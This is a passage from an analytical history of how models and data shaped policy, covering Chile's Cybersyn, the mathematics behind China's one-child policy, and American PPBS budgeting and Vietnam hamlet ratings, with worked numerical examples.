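Chile had about fifty computers, and the state computer company, ECOM, could spare time on only one of its four. Beer's solution was to connect the factories to that computer through telex machines, which send typed messages over a network. The state telecommunications company had 400 of these machines in storage, according to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*.

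CHECO ran on simulation software that Jay Forrester had developed. When its first runs on national statistics gave disappointing results, the team blamed out-of-date figures. That may have been right, but it was also convenient, because it strengthened the case for the rest of Cybersyn. The operations room had seven chairs in a circle, facing screens that looked like computer displays but showed slides. Graphic designers drew every chart by hand.

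### One figure from a textile mill

Factories typically reported on raw materials, energy and attendance. *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (Medina, 2015) reports that the share of workers present on a given day served as the measure of worker satisfaction. Beer's team called the share who were absent "social unease".

A hypothetical mill has 500 workers, of whom about 40 (8 per cent) are absent on a normal day. Engineers have visited the mill, drawn a flowchart of its work and set 12 per cent as the highest acceptable absence rate. One Monday, 90 workers (18 per cent) stay away. The mill sends the figure to Santiago by telex, and Cyberstride must classify it as a passing anomaly, a jump to a new level or the start of a trend.

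Cyberstride used Bayesian forecasting, which revises probabilities as new figures arrive. In a much simplified version, suppose that nine out of ten such jumps last a day and the tenth is permanent. Another high figure on the next day has a probability of 5 per cent after a passing anomaly and 95 per cent after a permanent change. If Tuesday's figure is also high, the probability of a permanent change rises from 10 per cent to

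(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 68 per cent

A third high figure on Wednesday raises the probability to about 98 per cent. A warning on Tuesday would be a false alarm about a third of the time, but waiting for Wednesday would lose a day. Someone has to decide whether a false alarm or a day's delay is worse. Rudner argued that any scientist who accepts a hypothesis makes the same kind of judgement.

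The next number, the recovery time, is the clearest example in Cybersyn of its makers turning a political value into a setting. Under Beer's plan, the mill's interventor would receive the warning first and have a fixed time, say five days, to deal with the problem. Only then would the program's operators alert CORFO's textile committee and later, if necessary, its general management. A longer recovery time would give the mill more independence but give less protection to the clothing factories that needed its cloth. Beer called choosing these periods "designing freedom".

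Operators did not give factories the planned head start over CORFO. Medina (2011) reports in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, based on archived telexes, that when a figure left its normal range, an ECOM employee alerted the factory, CORFO's telex room and Raúl Espejo, the project's director, at the same time. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that the results went to CORFO without any notice to the interventors. The accounts disagree about whether the factory was told, but in both it got no head start. Neither describes a decision to drop this part of the plan. Telling everyone at once may simply have been easier for a small staff in a hurry.

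The computer's slowness also made the system more useful to officials in Santiago than to factory managers. Processing delays on the first machine exceeded 48 hours, so the project moved to a less busy one. Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, recalls that reports took a few days, which the team called "almost real time". The mill's manager can see on Monday morning that 90 people are missing, and gains little from a report of it on Thursday. The same report would give an official in Santiago much more recent information than the economic statistics, which used to take six months to arrive.

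### What the figures left out

The government's main economic goal was to produce more. Average real wages in industry had risen by 30 per cent in Allende's first year, and without more goods to buy, the extra money would cause shortages and inflation. The government therefore had good reason to watch production, but this focus also affected how the system measured workers' satisfaction. Attendance shows how many people are available to work, so it would register discontent only once discontent began to reduce the supply of labour. The 90 absentees might be angry or might have the flu, and a very unhappy workforce may still turn up every day because it needs the wages.

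Beer did propose a more direct measure. Project Cyberfolk would have given a sample of households a dial to show pleasure or displeasure at politicians' televised speeches. The dial would have let people report their own feelings, but not what they objected to. The team built only a few prototypes.

Cyberstride also flagged any departure from the normal range as a possible problem, an approach better suited to running a steelworks than to carrying out a revolution. When Beer drafted a lecture on Cybersyn in early 1973, Espejo, Flores and a colleague replied that historical progress might require disequilibrium. Espejo added that if cyberneticians studied control but ignored power, governments might use their work for repression. Beer answered that he could not write his next book in one lecture.

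Cybersyn followed materials and products through state factories, but its boundary excluded much of what was going wrong, including inflation, hoarding for the black market and American financial pressure. In December 1972 Beer suggested extending the system to distribution and consumption. Flores, by then a minister, had come to doubt that even a finished system could deal with problems of that size.

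### Who modelled the factories

The project's engineers had instructions to model each factory together with its workers' committee. Kohn, an engineer who worked on textile factories, told Medina that the engineers often treated workers with condescension, or ignored them and dealt with the managers. Espejo remembers engineers agreeing on the indicators with both managers and workers. Both may be right about different factories, but Medina finds that most workers knew nothing of the system. Kohn had already complained to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met one manager whom the central idea really motivated, and that people accepted the work as a way to make traditional management more effective.

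The engineers' training also influenced the models. They timed the steps of production, as in Taylorism, which put efficiency first and gave managers more control over labour. Medina thinks they could have unintentionally built relationships into the models that ran counter to the government's programme.

Beer came to believe that workers should build the models themselves because they knew their factories best. But Medina points out that once the software contained the workers' knowledge, a later government or manager could use it without them. Electing representatives to run the system might not have helped, since a study of worker participation under Allende warned that such representatives tend to become a privileged class of administrators.

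Workers did benefit in at least one factory. The interventor at Mademsa, which made electrical equipment, recalled that employees used charts of the key figures to argue for bonuses. He had also been director of ECOM, so he had an interest in the project's reputation, but he conceded that the factory stopped work on Cybersyn when he left.

The design of the operations room reflected a choice that Allende had not asked for. Beer assumed that the men using it could not type, since secretaries did that, so the team gave them large buttons instead of a keyboard. He thought the buttons would let committees of factory workers use the room one day, and he was glad to do without the typist, the "girl" between the men and the machine. Medina observes that the project's idea of a worker did not include people with clerical jobs.

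Werner Ulrich, who devised the twelve questions about boundaries, published a critique of Cybersyn in 1981. According to Medina, he argued that it rested on a narrow idea of participation, benefited the state more than the workers, and equated important information with what a computer could identify. Cybersyn's treatment of attendance supports the last point well.

### The October strike

In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike against the government. It grew to include 40,000 drivers, along with shopkeepers, professionals and bank employees. An official in charge of energy recalled that the government had about 200 loyal trucks. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for areas including industry, transport, energy and health, all connected by the telex network. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day.

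The messages reported which roads were open, where trucks were and which factories lacked fuel. An interventor who was running out of fuel could ask the committee for that industry to look for another enterprise with some to spare. This was fairly close to the mutual adjustment in Beer's model, although the network also carried orders down from the palace. Unlike the telephone, telex left a written record, so officials could go back and correct mistakes.

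The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2022), in notes also titled *Project Cybersyn*, finds no sign that the government used the Cyberstride statistical software, the operations room or any cybernetic principle to coordinate its trucks, and says telegrams would have worked as well. Chilean workers also did much of the coordinating themselves. They kept factories running, adapted machines to new tasks and delivered essential goods directly to communities.

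The strike ended in a political settlement, in which Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet, although some retellings suggest that the government broke it with its network. The network helped his government hold out for longer and bargain from a better position. This was an achievement for a system in which only the communications worked as planned, and the government expanded the project afterwards. Allende told Congress that 26.7 per cent of the nationalised enterprises, which earned half of the sector's revenue, had joined to some extent by May 1973.

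### Judging an unfinished system

Shalizi concludes that a completed Cybersyn would have been a pioneering dashboard, a display that tracks performance figures and warns users when they change. He rejects the description of it as a decentralised planning system. A Soviet optimal plan would have calculated what each factory should make, whereas Cybersyn could only have warned, for example, that a mill was short of dye, leaving managers and officials to find some. Cybersyn would also have needed honestly reported figures, which Soviet planners could not count on either.

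This judgement is well supported, and it helps explain why Cybersyn's political values were so fragile. The makers of an optimising program can give workers' welfare a weight in its objective function. Cybersyn had no objective function, although its sponsors had a goal. They could build in their values only through the choice of figures, the normal ranges, the recovery times and the order in which people received the alerts. Staff could change that order without touching the software. Shalizi notes that the politics of a dashboard depend on who has access to the information, who may act on it and whom they answer to.

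Espejo thinks that critics concentrate too much on the equipment. He sees Cybersyn's great contribution as the Viable System Model, a way of organising relationships between people. Beer similarly complained that observers saw a set of gadgets and missed the plan to restructure management. But the Chilean experience is weak evidence for the model, because the planned levels of management in plants, enterprises and committees were never created. Espejo himself says that Cybersyn as a model for democracy remains a utopia. His priorities were also more practical in May 1973, when he wrote to Beer that ideological problems were secondary in the short term.

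Medina's view lies between these two. She argues that Chilean socialism really did influence the design, and that keeping a system tied to a set of values is much harder than designing it with them in mind. In 2015 she drew five lessons for governments that regulate by algorithm:

- The state can direct technology towards the interests of the wider public.
- Older technologies still have value.
- Protecting privacy prevents abuse and preserves freedom.
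- People need to be able to see how algorithms work, and to control them democratically.
- Designers should think about organisations and people together with machines, rather than look for technological fixes.

She acknowledges that parts of her argument are speculative, since nobody knows how Cybersyn would have worked in the long run. The telex network is good evidence for her lesson about using older technology, and the alerts are good evidence for her lesson about thinking about organisations. Her lesson about seeing inside algorithms is less secure, because it relies on Beer's proposal that workers build the models and so learn how the software judged their factory, which never happened.

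Medina's example for privacy is more convincing. Each factory sent only ten or twelve figures a day, so the government could not see most of what happened there. This limit protected factories better than the recovery time did, because it did not depend on anyone's restraint. It existed largely because people had to type the numbers and one computer had to process them. Technology no longer imposes such a limit, she points out, so designers who want one have to choose it.

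### Safeguards and who enforces them

Beer knew that others might use his tools without sharing his aims. In April 1973 he warned that if people dismantled the invention and used only parts of it, those parts could become instruments of oppression. Brazil and South Africa, both under repressive governments, had already invited him to build similar systems. By his account, members of Chile's opposition parties had also written to praise the design but left out the workers' participation.

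*The Political Sins of Cybernetics* (Figueroa, 2023), a review of Evgeny Morozov's podcast *The Santiago Boys*, discusses Morozov's comparison of Cybersyn with Operation Condor, the South American dictatorships' joint campaign against their opponents. Figueroa concludes that the same technology can serve completely different political goals. A telex line can carry a list of suspects as easily as a request for fuel, though the resemblance does not show that Condor borrowed anything from Cybersyn.

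A better design could have protected the factories somewhat better. The program could have sent its warnings only to the mill until the five days were up. But a state company ran the computer, and the mill's figures passed through CORFO's telex room on the way to it. Medina remarks that undoing the safeguard may have taken only a short walk from that room to a nearby office. Shalizi observes that with modern technology each manager could have a separate detector, so the figures might never need to leave the factory. That would be a much stronger safeguard, because officials would not have the figures they need to react early.

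Even then, a government could order the mill to hand over its figures. To refuse, the mill would need a rule that bound CORFO and someone with the power to enforce it, such as a court. Medina describes no such protection for the recovery time, and she suggests that algorithms should become more like law, with public oversight of how governments develop and adopt them. In practice, the interventors could resist because Espejo and Benadof lacked the authority to make factories take part. The team had to keep reminding managers to send their daily figures. This gave managers some independence from Santiago, but it didn't give workers more say in how the factories ran.

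## What happens when human behaviour becomes a control variable?

China's birth planners could fine couples, demolish their houses and take them away for surgery, powers that Cybersyn's engineers lacked. Between 1978 and 1980 the missile scientist Song Jian applied optimal control, the mathematics engineers use to steer a rocket to its target, to China's population. The control variable was the number of children each woman had. In September 1980 the Communist Party called on its members to have only one child, and historians still disagree about how much Song's mathematics contributed to that decision.

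### An island with the wrong age structure

In the spring of 1975, Song visited Twente University of Technology in the Netherlands with a Chinese delegation. Geert Jan Olsder, a young mathematician, showed him round. When Olsder ran out of conversation, he took Song to the campus bar and described his group's work on population. In an interview with Waning in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, Olsder recalls that Song was interested at once. The Dutch group had imagined an island without migration whose people had an undesirable mix of ages, and asked how to correct that mix.

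Olsder and Strijbos, in *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, write p(t, r) for the density of people aged r at time t. Everyone ages as time passes, and some die, so

∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂r = −μ(r) × p

where μ(r) is the death rate at age r. The left side is the change in the size of a group as its members grow older, and the right side is the loss through death. New people enter only at age zero, so p(t, 0) = u(t), the number of births per unit of time. The planner sets u and nothing else. The aim is to move from the present age profile to a smaller one in the shortest possible time.

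With no other limits, the planner can simply cut births at once to the level that sustains the smaller population, then wait one lifetime for everyone born earlier to die. In the meantime, a few young people may have to support many old ones. Olsder and Strijbos therefore added a constraint that working-age people must always make up a minimum share of the population.

In their first example, which they call not very realistic, everyone lives for exactly one standard lifetime and the first half of life counts as working age. Workers must make up at least a third of the population, and the planner has two lifetimes to shrink it. The best plan halves births immediately and then twice more at intervals of half a lifetime, leaving the population at an eighth of its original size. If workers had to make up half the population instead, births could not fall at all. The required share, which determines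 how far the population can shrink, depends partly on facts about productivity, but how heavy a burden workers should carry is a value choice.

Olsder and Strijbos wrote that they were not concerned with the social and political problems of managing a population and had not considered a minimum level of fertility. Women do not appear in their equations, so a plan that is optimal for the age profile could require any number of children per woman, including none.

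### Song's version

Song had trained in the Soviet Union, specialised in cybernetics and worked at a missile laboratory. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) explains that his patron was Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser. It adds that Mao's government had nearly destroyed sociology and demography, while most defence scientists kept working. When China's leaders wanted population forecasts, the missile scientists had computers and political standing that the few remaining demographers lacked.

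Song's model uses the same equation for ageing and death but makes births depend on women:

p(t, 0) = β(t) × ∫ k(r) h(r) p(t, r) dr

Here k(r) is the proportion of people aged r who are female, and h(r) describes how women's births are spread over their fertile years. The integral sums over the fertile ages. The control variable β(t) is the number of children each woman would have at the birth rates of the time, which demographers call the total fertility rate. In *On Stability Theory of Population Systems and Critical Fertility Rates of Women*, Song (1981) proved that a critical value of β separates population growth from decline, and put it at 2.17 for China.

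Song's group, which drew on *The Limits to Growth*, held that China's optimal population was 650 to 700 million, about two-thirds of its size in 1980, and that the country should reach this level in about a century. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that the group wanted to stop population growth as fast as possible, with fertility closer to one child per woman than to two.

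*Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) reports that the group also projected a population of 4.3 billion by 2080 if women went on having three children each. The arithmetic is plausible, since three children per woman make each generation over 40 per cent larger than the last. But Chinese fertility had already dropped below three, from nearly six in 1970, so this was a poor forecast of what would happen without a one-child rule.

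Besides making a forecast, anyone who calls a population of 700 million "optimal" has to decide what standard of living to aim for and how much the wishes of people who want a second child should count against that goal.

### One child, three generations

A simplified calculation shows how the recommended path changes the age structure. Suppose each person spends 28 years as a child, 28 as a worker and 28 in old age, and there are 100 million people in each group. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so with one child per woman each generation is 1/2.1, or about 48 per cent, the size of the last.

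| Millions | Children | Workers | Old people | Workers' share | Old people per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33% | 1 |
| After 28 years | 48 | 100 | 100 | 40% | 1 |
| After 56 years | 23 | 48 | 100 | 28% | 2.1 |
| After 84 years | 11 | 23 | 48 | 28% | 2.1 |

For the first 28 years the economy benefits, because there are fewer children to support and just as many workers. Then the small generation reaches working age and the number of old people per worker doubles. Stopping the policy after 28 years would not prevent this. There would still be only 48 million workers for 100 million old people, and those workers would also have 48 million children to bring up, which would reduce the workers' share of the population to 24 per cent.

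The Dutch constraint could have caught this problem. If workers had to make up at least 30 per cent of the population, the one-child path would satisfy the rule comfortably for a generation and then break it. The method checks the whole period in advance, so it would reject that path.

Song's group knew about population ageing. On 7 March 1980 Song, the population economist Tian Xueyuan and two colleagues published an article on population targets in the *People's Daily*. Eleven days later the paper published an article by Tian on ageing. Tian also drafted a report from the meetings on population that the party leadership commissioned that year. In its open letter that September, the party told people worried about ageing that it would take at least forty years to appear. The party added that the country could adopt a different policy in thirty years, when population growth was a less severe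 problem.

The timing was roughly right, since 13.5 per cent of Chinese people were 65 or older by 2020, compared with less than 5 per cent in 1980. The planners acknowledged ageing but gave it little weight, although a government that accepts sacrifices for the sake of the population in 2080 can hardly dismiss a problem in 2020 as too distant.

### What the equation held fixed

The proportion of females, k(r), was an input to the model, but the policy changed it. Many rural families needed a son to work the land and to support them in old age, since few had pensions. Under a one-child limit, some parents who wanted a boy aborted female foetuses, or gave up, abandoned or killed their daughters. By 2010 about 118 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a natural figure of about 105. Parents had preferred boys before the policy, as Olsder told Waning, but a couple who may have three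 children can usually keep trying until they have a son.

A shortage of girls also shifts the critical fertility rate. If Song's 2.17 assumes 105 boys per 100 girls, a ratio of 118 raises the critical rate to about 2.3, because a smaller share of each generation can bear children. Lowering β therefore changed another quantity in the same equation.

The model also left out how a government lowers β, the step that corresponds to a motor turning a rocket's fin. In China in 1983, medical staff carried out 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilisations and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices (IUDs), according to Whyte, Wang and Cai. The demographer Liang Zhongtang's essay on the origins of the policy, *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景* (2009), describes officials leading away families' cattle, demolishing houses and escorting groups of people to operations.

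Optimal control could have included some of this. Engineers often add a penalty for a rocket's fuel use to the objective function, and a population planner could add one for every birth the state prevents against the parents' will. Leaders would then have had to set the penalty's weight, which means deciding how many forced abortions a smaller population was worth. Someone who thinks no number is acceptable could make consent a constraint instead, but Olsder and Strijbos included neither the penalty nor the constraint.

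Rural resistance soon forced the government to reconsider. Liang reports that in September 1981 the party's secretariat considered allowing all rural couples two children, or allowing a second child only if the first was a girl. Most provincial party leaders wanted to keep the policy strict. The 1982 directive allowed a second child only to rural couples with "real difficulties". Officials had chosen the vague wording because they feared that mentioning daughters would encourage the preference for sons, but many local governments used it to keep refusing permission. The exception for daughters did not apply across most of the country until about 1992. It reduced hardship for many families, but it also wrote into policy the idea that a daughter was not enough.

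Fertility didn't respond mechanically to the planners' decisions. It fell in 1980, then rose again and fluctuated for most of the decade. One reason was a new marriage law, which set minimum ages higher than the old law's but lower than those officials had enforced in the 1970s, so people married about two years younger. Whyte, Wang and Cai cite an estimate that earlier marriage caused at least 16 per cent of the rise in fertility in 1981.

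### Did the projections produce the policy?

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has made the best-known case that Song Jian's computer projections helped persuade China's leaders to adopt the one-child policy. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), she argues that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, and rejects the common American view that it was simply the product of a repressive communist regime. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that Song drew on the resources and prestige of defence science to redefine the population problem and persuade the leaders that one child for all was "the only way out". According to Marketplace's summary of her book (2010), his projections "wowed" the audience at key meetings.

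In December 1979, Liang saw Song's colleague Li Guangyuan tell a conference in Chengdu that a computer could project the population a hundred years ahead in less than an hour. The delegates were impressed, including a senior birth-planning official on the platform. A year earlier, the organisers of a similar conference had let Li listen but not take part, because they couldn't see what engineers had to do with the subject.

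But the dates in Liang's account count against Greenhalgh's thesis:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June to October 1978 | Vice-Premier Chen Muhua's birth-planning group proposes "one is best, two at most", and the party approves |
| January 1979 | Officials call for financial penalties for second births |
| December 1979 | Chen announces that "two at most" no longer applies |
| February and March 1980 | Newspapers publicise the projections by Song's group |
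| September 1980 | The party's open letter asks members to have one child |

Liang concludes from letters between Chen, Qian Xuesen and an economist in February 1980 that Chen had not noticed Song's research before then. In his view, Song therefore publicised and justified a decision that politicians had already made. The government kept the one-child rule while changing its stated goal, which supports this view. Officials first defended the rule as a way to bring annual population growth below 1 per cent by 1980, then to reach zero growth by 2000, and finally to keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000.

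Liang had a stake in the argument, because in 1979 he had proposed the losing alternative, a two-child limit with late marriage and long gaps between births. He also could not find the original records of the June 1978 meeting. But later calculations support his alternative. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) recounts that Greenhalgh herself and the demographer John Bongaarts showed in 1985 that Liang's plan could keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. A one-child rule was unnecessary for that goal, but two children per woman would have been too many for Song's goal of 700 million or fewer by 2080. The choice of goal largely determined the recommendation, as it did with Forrester's city.

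Coercion also predated Song's projections. In 1971 the State Council set national targets for slower population growth. The "later, longer, fewer" campaign that followed set minimum ages for marriage, required four years between births and allowed two children in cities and three in the countryside. Whyte, Wang and Cai describe birth planners who tracked women's menstrual cycles, factories with quotas for pregnancies, and threats to deny a child the registration needed for rations and schooling. IUD insertions rose from 6.2 million in 1971 to 14 million in 1973. By the end of the decade fertility was 2.7 or 2.8 births per woman, so as much as three-quarters of the decline since 1970 came before the one-child policy began.

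A model causes a policy if the government would have done something very different without it. By that test, Song's model did not cause coercive birth planning, and it probably did not cause the one-child rule either. A model can also lead politicians to choose one of the options they are already considering. Song's model more plausibly had this effect, since the 1978 proposal took about four months to write and approve, which Liang thinks may reflect hesitation or disagreement. Greenhalgh's 2005 article also credits "scientific decision-making" with ending a political deadlock. If Liang has read the letters correctly, though, Chen had dropped "two at most" before she knew of Song's work.

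The best-supported view is that the projections justified the policy and made it harder to oppose. This may have mattered a great deal, because a party official could argue with Chen about whether peasants would accept one child but would have found it much harder to dispute a computer forecast of 4.3 billion people. Olsder thinks China would have introduced the policy without his paper, perhaps in a different form or at a different time. He has an obvious reason to hope so, but the dates support his view.

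### How many births did the policy prevent?

The Chinese government's figure of 400 million prevented births comes from another projection. In the late 1990s a study for the birth-planning commission drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998 and counted the difference from the actual rates as 338 million prevented births. Officials later raised the figure to 400 million, and by 2009 they were counting from 1980 instead of 1970, which credited the one-child policy with the steep decline of the 1970s.

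Whyte, Wang and Cai called the claim "entirely bogus". The straight line implied 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. In 16 countries that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970, the average had fallen to 22 by then without a policy like China's. They also argued that China's economic boom would have made births fall even faster in China than in those countries.

Goodkind replied that the critics had never worked out what their own comparison implied. He projected China's population as if its fertility had followed the path of the 16 countries, and found that it would have been 520 million larger in 2015. He attributed 400 million of that to the one-child policy. When he instead used Vietnam, which he considers the country most like China, the total was 360 million. Vietnam had its own two-child policy, but its fines were two to seven months' income, compared with two to seven years'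 in China. The 360 million therefore excludes any reduction that a milder policy would have achieved. Goodkind also argued that China reached very low fertility two or three decades early for a country with its income.

Wang and colleagues dismissed his work as "spreadsheet demography", in which human beings are units to fit into a model. They also pointed out that his method gives only 257 million by 2005 when compared with Vietnam and 381 million when compared with the 16 countries, both below the government's claim for that year.

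The main factual dispute is about how much Chinese fertility would have risen in 1980 without the one-child policy. Hvistendahl (2017), in *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, reports that Goodkind assumed a jump from 2.8 to 4.0 in a single year, as people married earlier and had children they had postponed. His critics calculated that his results required a jump to 4.6. At the start of the American baby boom, fertility rose by less than 0.5 in a year. Some rebound is likely, since Chinese fertility did rise in 1981 despite the policy, but a jump of 1.2 is hard to believe.

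Goodkind's case is therefore stronger for the whole programme since 1970 than for the one-child policy alone. Even his lower estimate for the programme is in the hundreds of millions. Estimates for the one-child policy range from about 100 million, which he attributes to Wang and Cai, to his own 400 million. Greenhalgh told Hvistendahl that nobody can separate the effects of policy and social change, because each influenced the other.

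The two sides also disagree about whether anyone should produce such a number. Wang called Goodkind's paper "morally irresponsible", and some scholars feared that people would use it to defend the policy after the fact. Goodkind answered that demographers routinely estimate the effects of famines, and I agree that an estimate is not an endorsement. But people have often used "births averted" to measure success, as when a Chinese official presented the 400 million at the 2009 climate conference as a contribution to fighting global warming. Using the figure this way counts every prevented birth as a benefit and leaves out what the parents wanted.

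### From limiting births to encouraging them

China replaced the one-child limit with a two-child limit in 2016 and a three-child limit in 2021. Its population has been shrinking since 2022, and kindergarten enrolment fell by about a quarter between 2020 and 2024. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the population at about 630 million in 2100, slightly below the range that Song's group considered optimal. The government is now trying to prevent such a decline. In 2025 it began paying parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, and in January 2026 it ended a tax exemption for condoms and other contraceptives.

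## How do categories and data carry political judgements?

China's planners counted every prevented birth as a gain, whatever the parents had wanted. American officials made similar choices in the 1960s and 1970s when they decided which purpose a programme served, what made a Vietnamese hamlet secure and which parts of Los Angeles were blighted. Some of the data were bad, as critics often complained, but correct figures would not have settled other disputes, because people disagreed about what to count.

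### One purpose for each activity

An ordinary government budget lists what each office buys, such as salaries, fuel and paper. The Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) grouped spending by purpose instead. Robert McNamara introduced it at the Pentagon after becoming Secretary of Defense in 1961. The Air Force and the Navy had been planning their nuclear weapons separately. McNamara's analysts put bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines into one programme to compare the cost of different ways of doing the same job. In 1965 President Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt the system. Each agency had to draw up a programme structure, a list of its purposes with its activities sorted under them.

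The comparison is useful when the activities under a heading really do have the same purpose, but many have more than one. The B-52 bomber belonged to the Pentagon's strategic programme, which was for nuclear war, yet from 1965 B-52s were dropping conventional bombs on South Vietnam. Among civilian programmes, the National School Lunch Act of 1946 aimed both to protect children's health and to create demand for American farm produce. Suppose, to use invented figures, that three programmes cost the same and that analysts have measured their benefits perfectly:

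| | Gain to farmers | Gain to children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| School lunches | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Buying surplus crops | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Children's clinics | 0 | 95 | 95 |

The lunches score 60 against 90 for crop purchases if the government files them under farm support, and 70 against 95 for clinics if it files them under child health. In either case, an analyst who compares programmes only within the category will recommend cutting the lunches, even though they have the largest total gain.

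Counting both gains avoids this mistake, but the agency must then decide how much a gain to a child counts relative to the same gain to a farmer. The lunches beat the clinics only if the child's gain counts for less than 2.4 times the farmer's. The agency could instead split the cost of the lunches between the two purposes, but no fact determines how much of a school cook's wages is farm support.

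In *PPBS*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1967) distinguished two kinds of efficiency. In "pure efficiency", someone else sets the objective and a technician finds the cheapest way to meet it. In "mixed efficiency", the analyst changes the objective to suit the money available. For example, if the budget covers lunches for only half of poor children, an analyst might change the aim from feeding every poor child to raising average nutrition. This change is a political decision, though it may look technical.

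Changing an aim after learning what it would take to achieve is often sensible, and Hitch had urged military analysts to help clarify objectives. *Policy Analysis as Heuristic Aid* lists inventing and reformulating objectives, and recognising that people hold several at once, among the marks of good analysis. Wildavsky's distinction is still useful because it shows when a minister needs to approve the new aim.

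In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), Wildavsky argued that the programme structure was the worst part of PPBS, because agencies collected masses of data under vague headings that helped nobody decide anything. He wanted to keep the analysis of particular policies and drop the rest. He also claimed that nobody knew how to do programme budgeting. White notes in *The Impact of Management Science on Political Decision Making* that many state and local governments were also adopting the method.

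Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, had examined studies of crime, waste and transport that California commissioned from aerospace companies. In *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972), she argued that the analysts' definition of a social system largely determined their findings. They also tended to leave out whatever they could not quantify. It also mattered who drew up the categories. Radin, in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field*, recalls that the early policy analysis units were meant to sit at the top of their organisations and serve senior officials. A school cook or a farmer was therefore unlikely to have much say in what school lunches were for.

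Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director, defended the system in *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending* (1968). He accepted that politicians can often agree on a programme without agreeing on its purpose. A senator from a farm state and one from a poor city could both vote for school lunches. Schultze wanted analysts to join this bargaining rather than replace it, as "partisan efficiency advocates" who would argue for getting more from the money. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven, who led systems analysis at the Pentagon, and K. Wayne Smith argued that officials had to make judgements with or without analysis, and that explicit analysis let other people check the assumptions.

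This defence works well for a study of what lunches do for farmers and for children, but less well for the programme structure, because an agency that has already filed lunches under one heading may never commission such a study. Congress meanwhile kept voting money under the old accounts, so agencies had to keep two sets of categories and translate between them. In 1971 the budget office stopped requiring civilian agencies to submit PPBS documents, which ended the system outside the Pentagon.

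### Grading every hamlet

McNamara also asked for a way to measure progress in the Vietnam War, and the Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967. Every month, an American adviser in each district graded each hamlet from A (best) to E on topics including Viet Cong attacks, local defence, schools, medical care and public works. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) describes the advisers as army officers who lived in their districts with small staffs. In 1969, the adviser in half the districts had 36 or more hamlets to grade each month.

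Each hamlet's overall rating was the average of its scores, with an A counting as 5 and an E as 1. This treats security and development as interchangeable. If there are equal numbers of topics on each, a hamlet with a D on every security topic and a B on every development topic averages a C, the same as a hamlet with a C on every topic. The first hamlet may have a new clinic but also guerrillas at night. Whether the clinic makes up for the guerrillas is a value choice, and anyone who averages the scores makes that choice, even without considering it.

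In 1967 the army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, an American research company, to test the ratings. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), Pool, Fowler and colleagues questioned advisers in forty districts and sent Vietnamese students to interview 543 villagers and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets. Analysts turned the answers into grades and compared them with the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of grades rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

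| Advisers' ratings compared with those of | All topics | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | Too little information | Too little information |

The figures are less impressive than Pool and colleagues suggested when they called the security ratings highly reliable and the whole system "basically sound". A correlation of 0.53 means that one rating accounts for only about 28 per cent of the variation in the other. Advisers' and villagers' ratings were within one grade of each other in 69 per cent of hamlets, but by the study's own calculation chance would have produced 67 per cent.

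The comparisons were not fully independent either. The analysts worked from the same interviews with chiefs and villagers, and 18 of the 40 advisers named village and hamlet chiefs among their own sources. An adviser who repeats what a chief told him will agree with the chief even if the chief is wrong. Pool and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested whether observers agreed (reliability) but not whether they were right (validity).

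Some of the disagreement came from errors that more staff and better training could have reduced. Fewer than half the advisers knew any Vietnamese. Seven of the eleven advisers who thought security was poor visited less than 60 per cent of their hamlets, so they knew least about the most dangerous places. The interviewers could not enter hamlets rated E or controlled by the Viet Cong. That gap could have made the ratings look better than they were, since nobody checked the hardest cases. It could also have made them look worse, because observers agree more easily when the hamlets they compare are very different.

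Advisers also had a reason to report progress, because their superiors might judge them by it, just as Soviet managers had a reason to distort their output. The study found no sign that ratings gradually rose during an adviser's tour, but it recommended that the army reward candour and accuracy rather than progress.

More training might not have led advisers and villagers to agree about development. An adviser may count a finished school building while a parent wants to know whether the teacher turns up, and both can be right about the facts. Pool and colleagues noted that the advisers might be the better judges, and proposed studying five or six hamlets closely to find out why the ratings differed.

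### How rounding affected bombing

In 1969 the military began replacing the advisers' overall impressions with a formula. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the formula from archived tapes and manuals. Advisers and their staffs answered 169 questions, most of which fed into nineteen submodels on subjects such as enemy activity, law enforcement, education and land tenure. In each submodel, the computer first treated all five grades as equally likely for a hamlet, then revised the probabilities with every answer.

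Suppose guerrillas enter the village during the month. Suppose also that this happens in 5 per cent of A hamlets, 15 per cent of B, 30 per cent of C, 60 per cent of D and 90 per cent of E. These are invented figures. After that one answer, the chances that the hamlet is an A, B, C, D or E are 2.5, 7.5, 15, 30 and 45 per cent. The average score is

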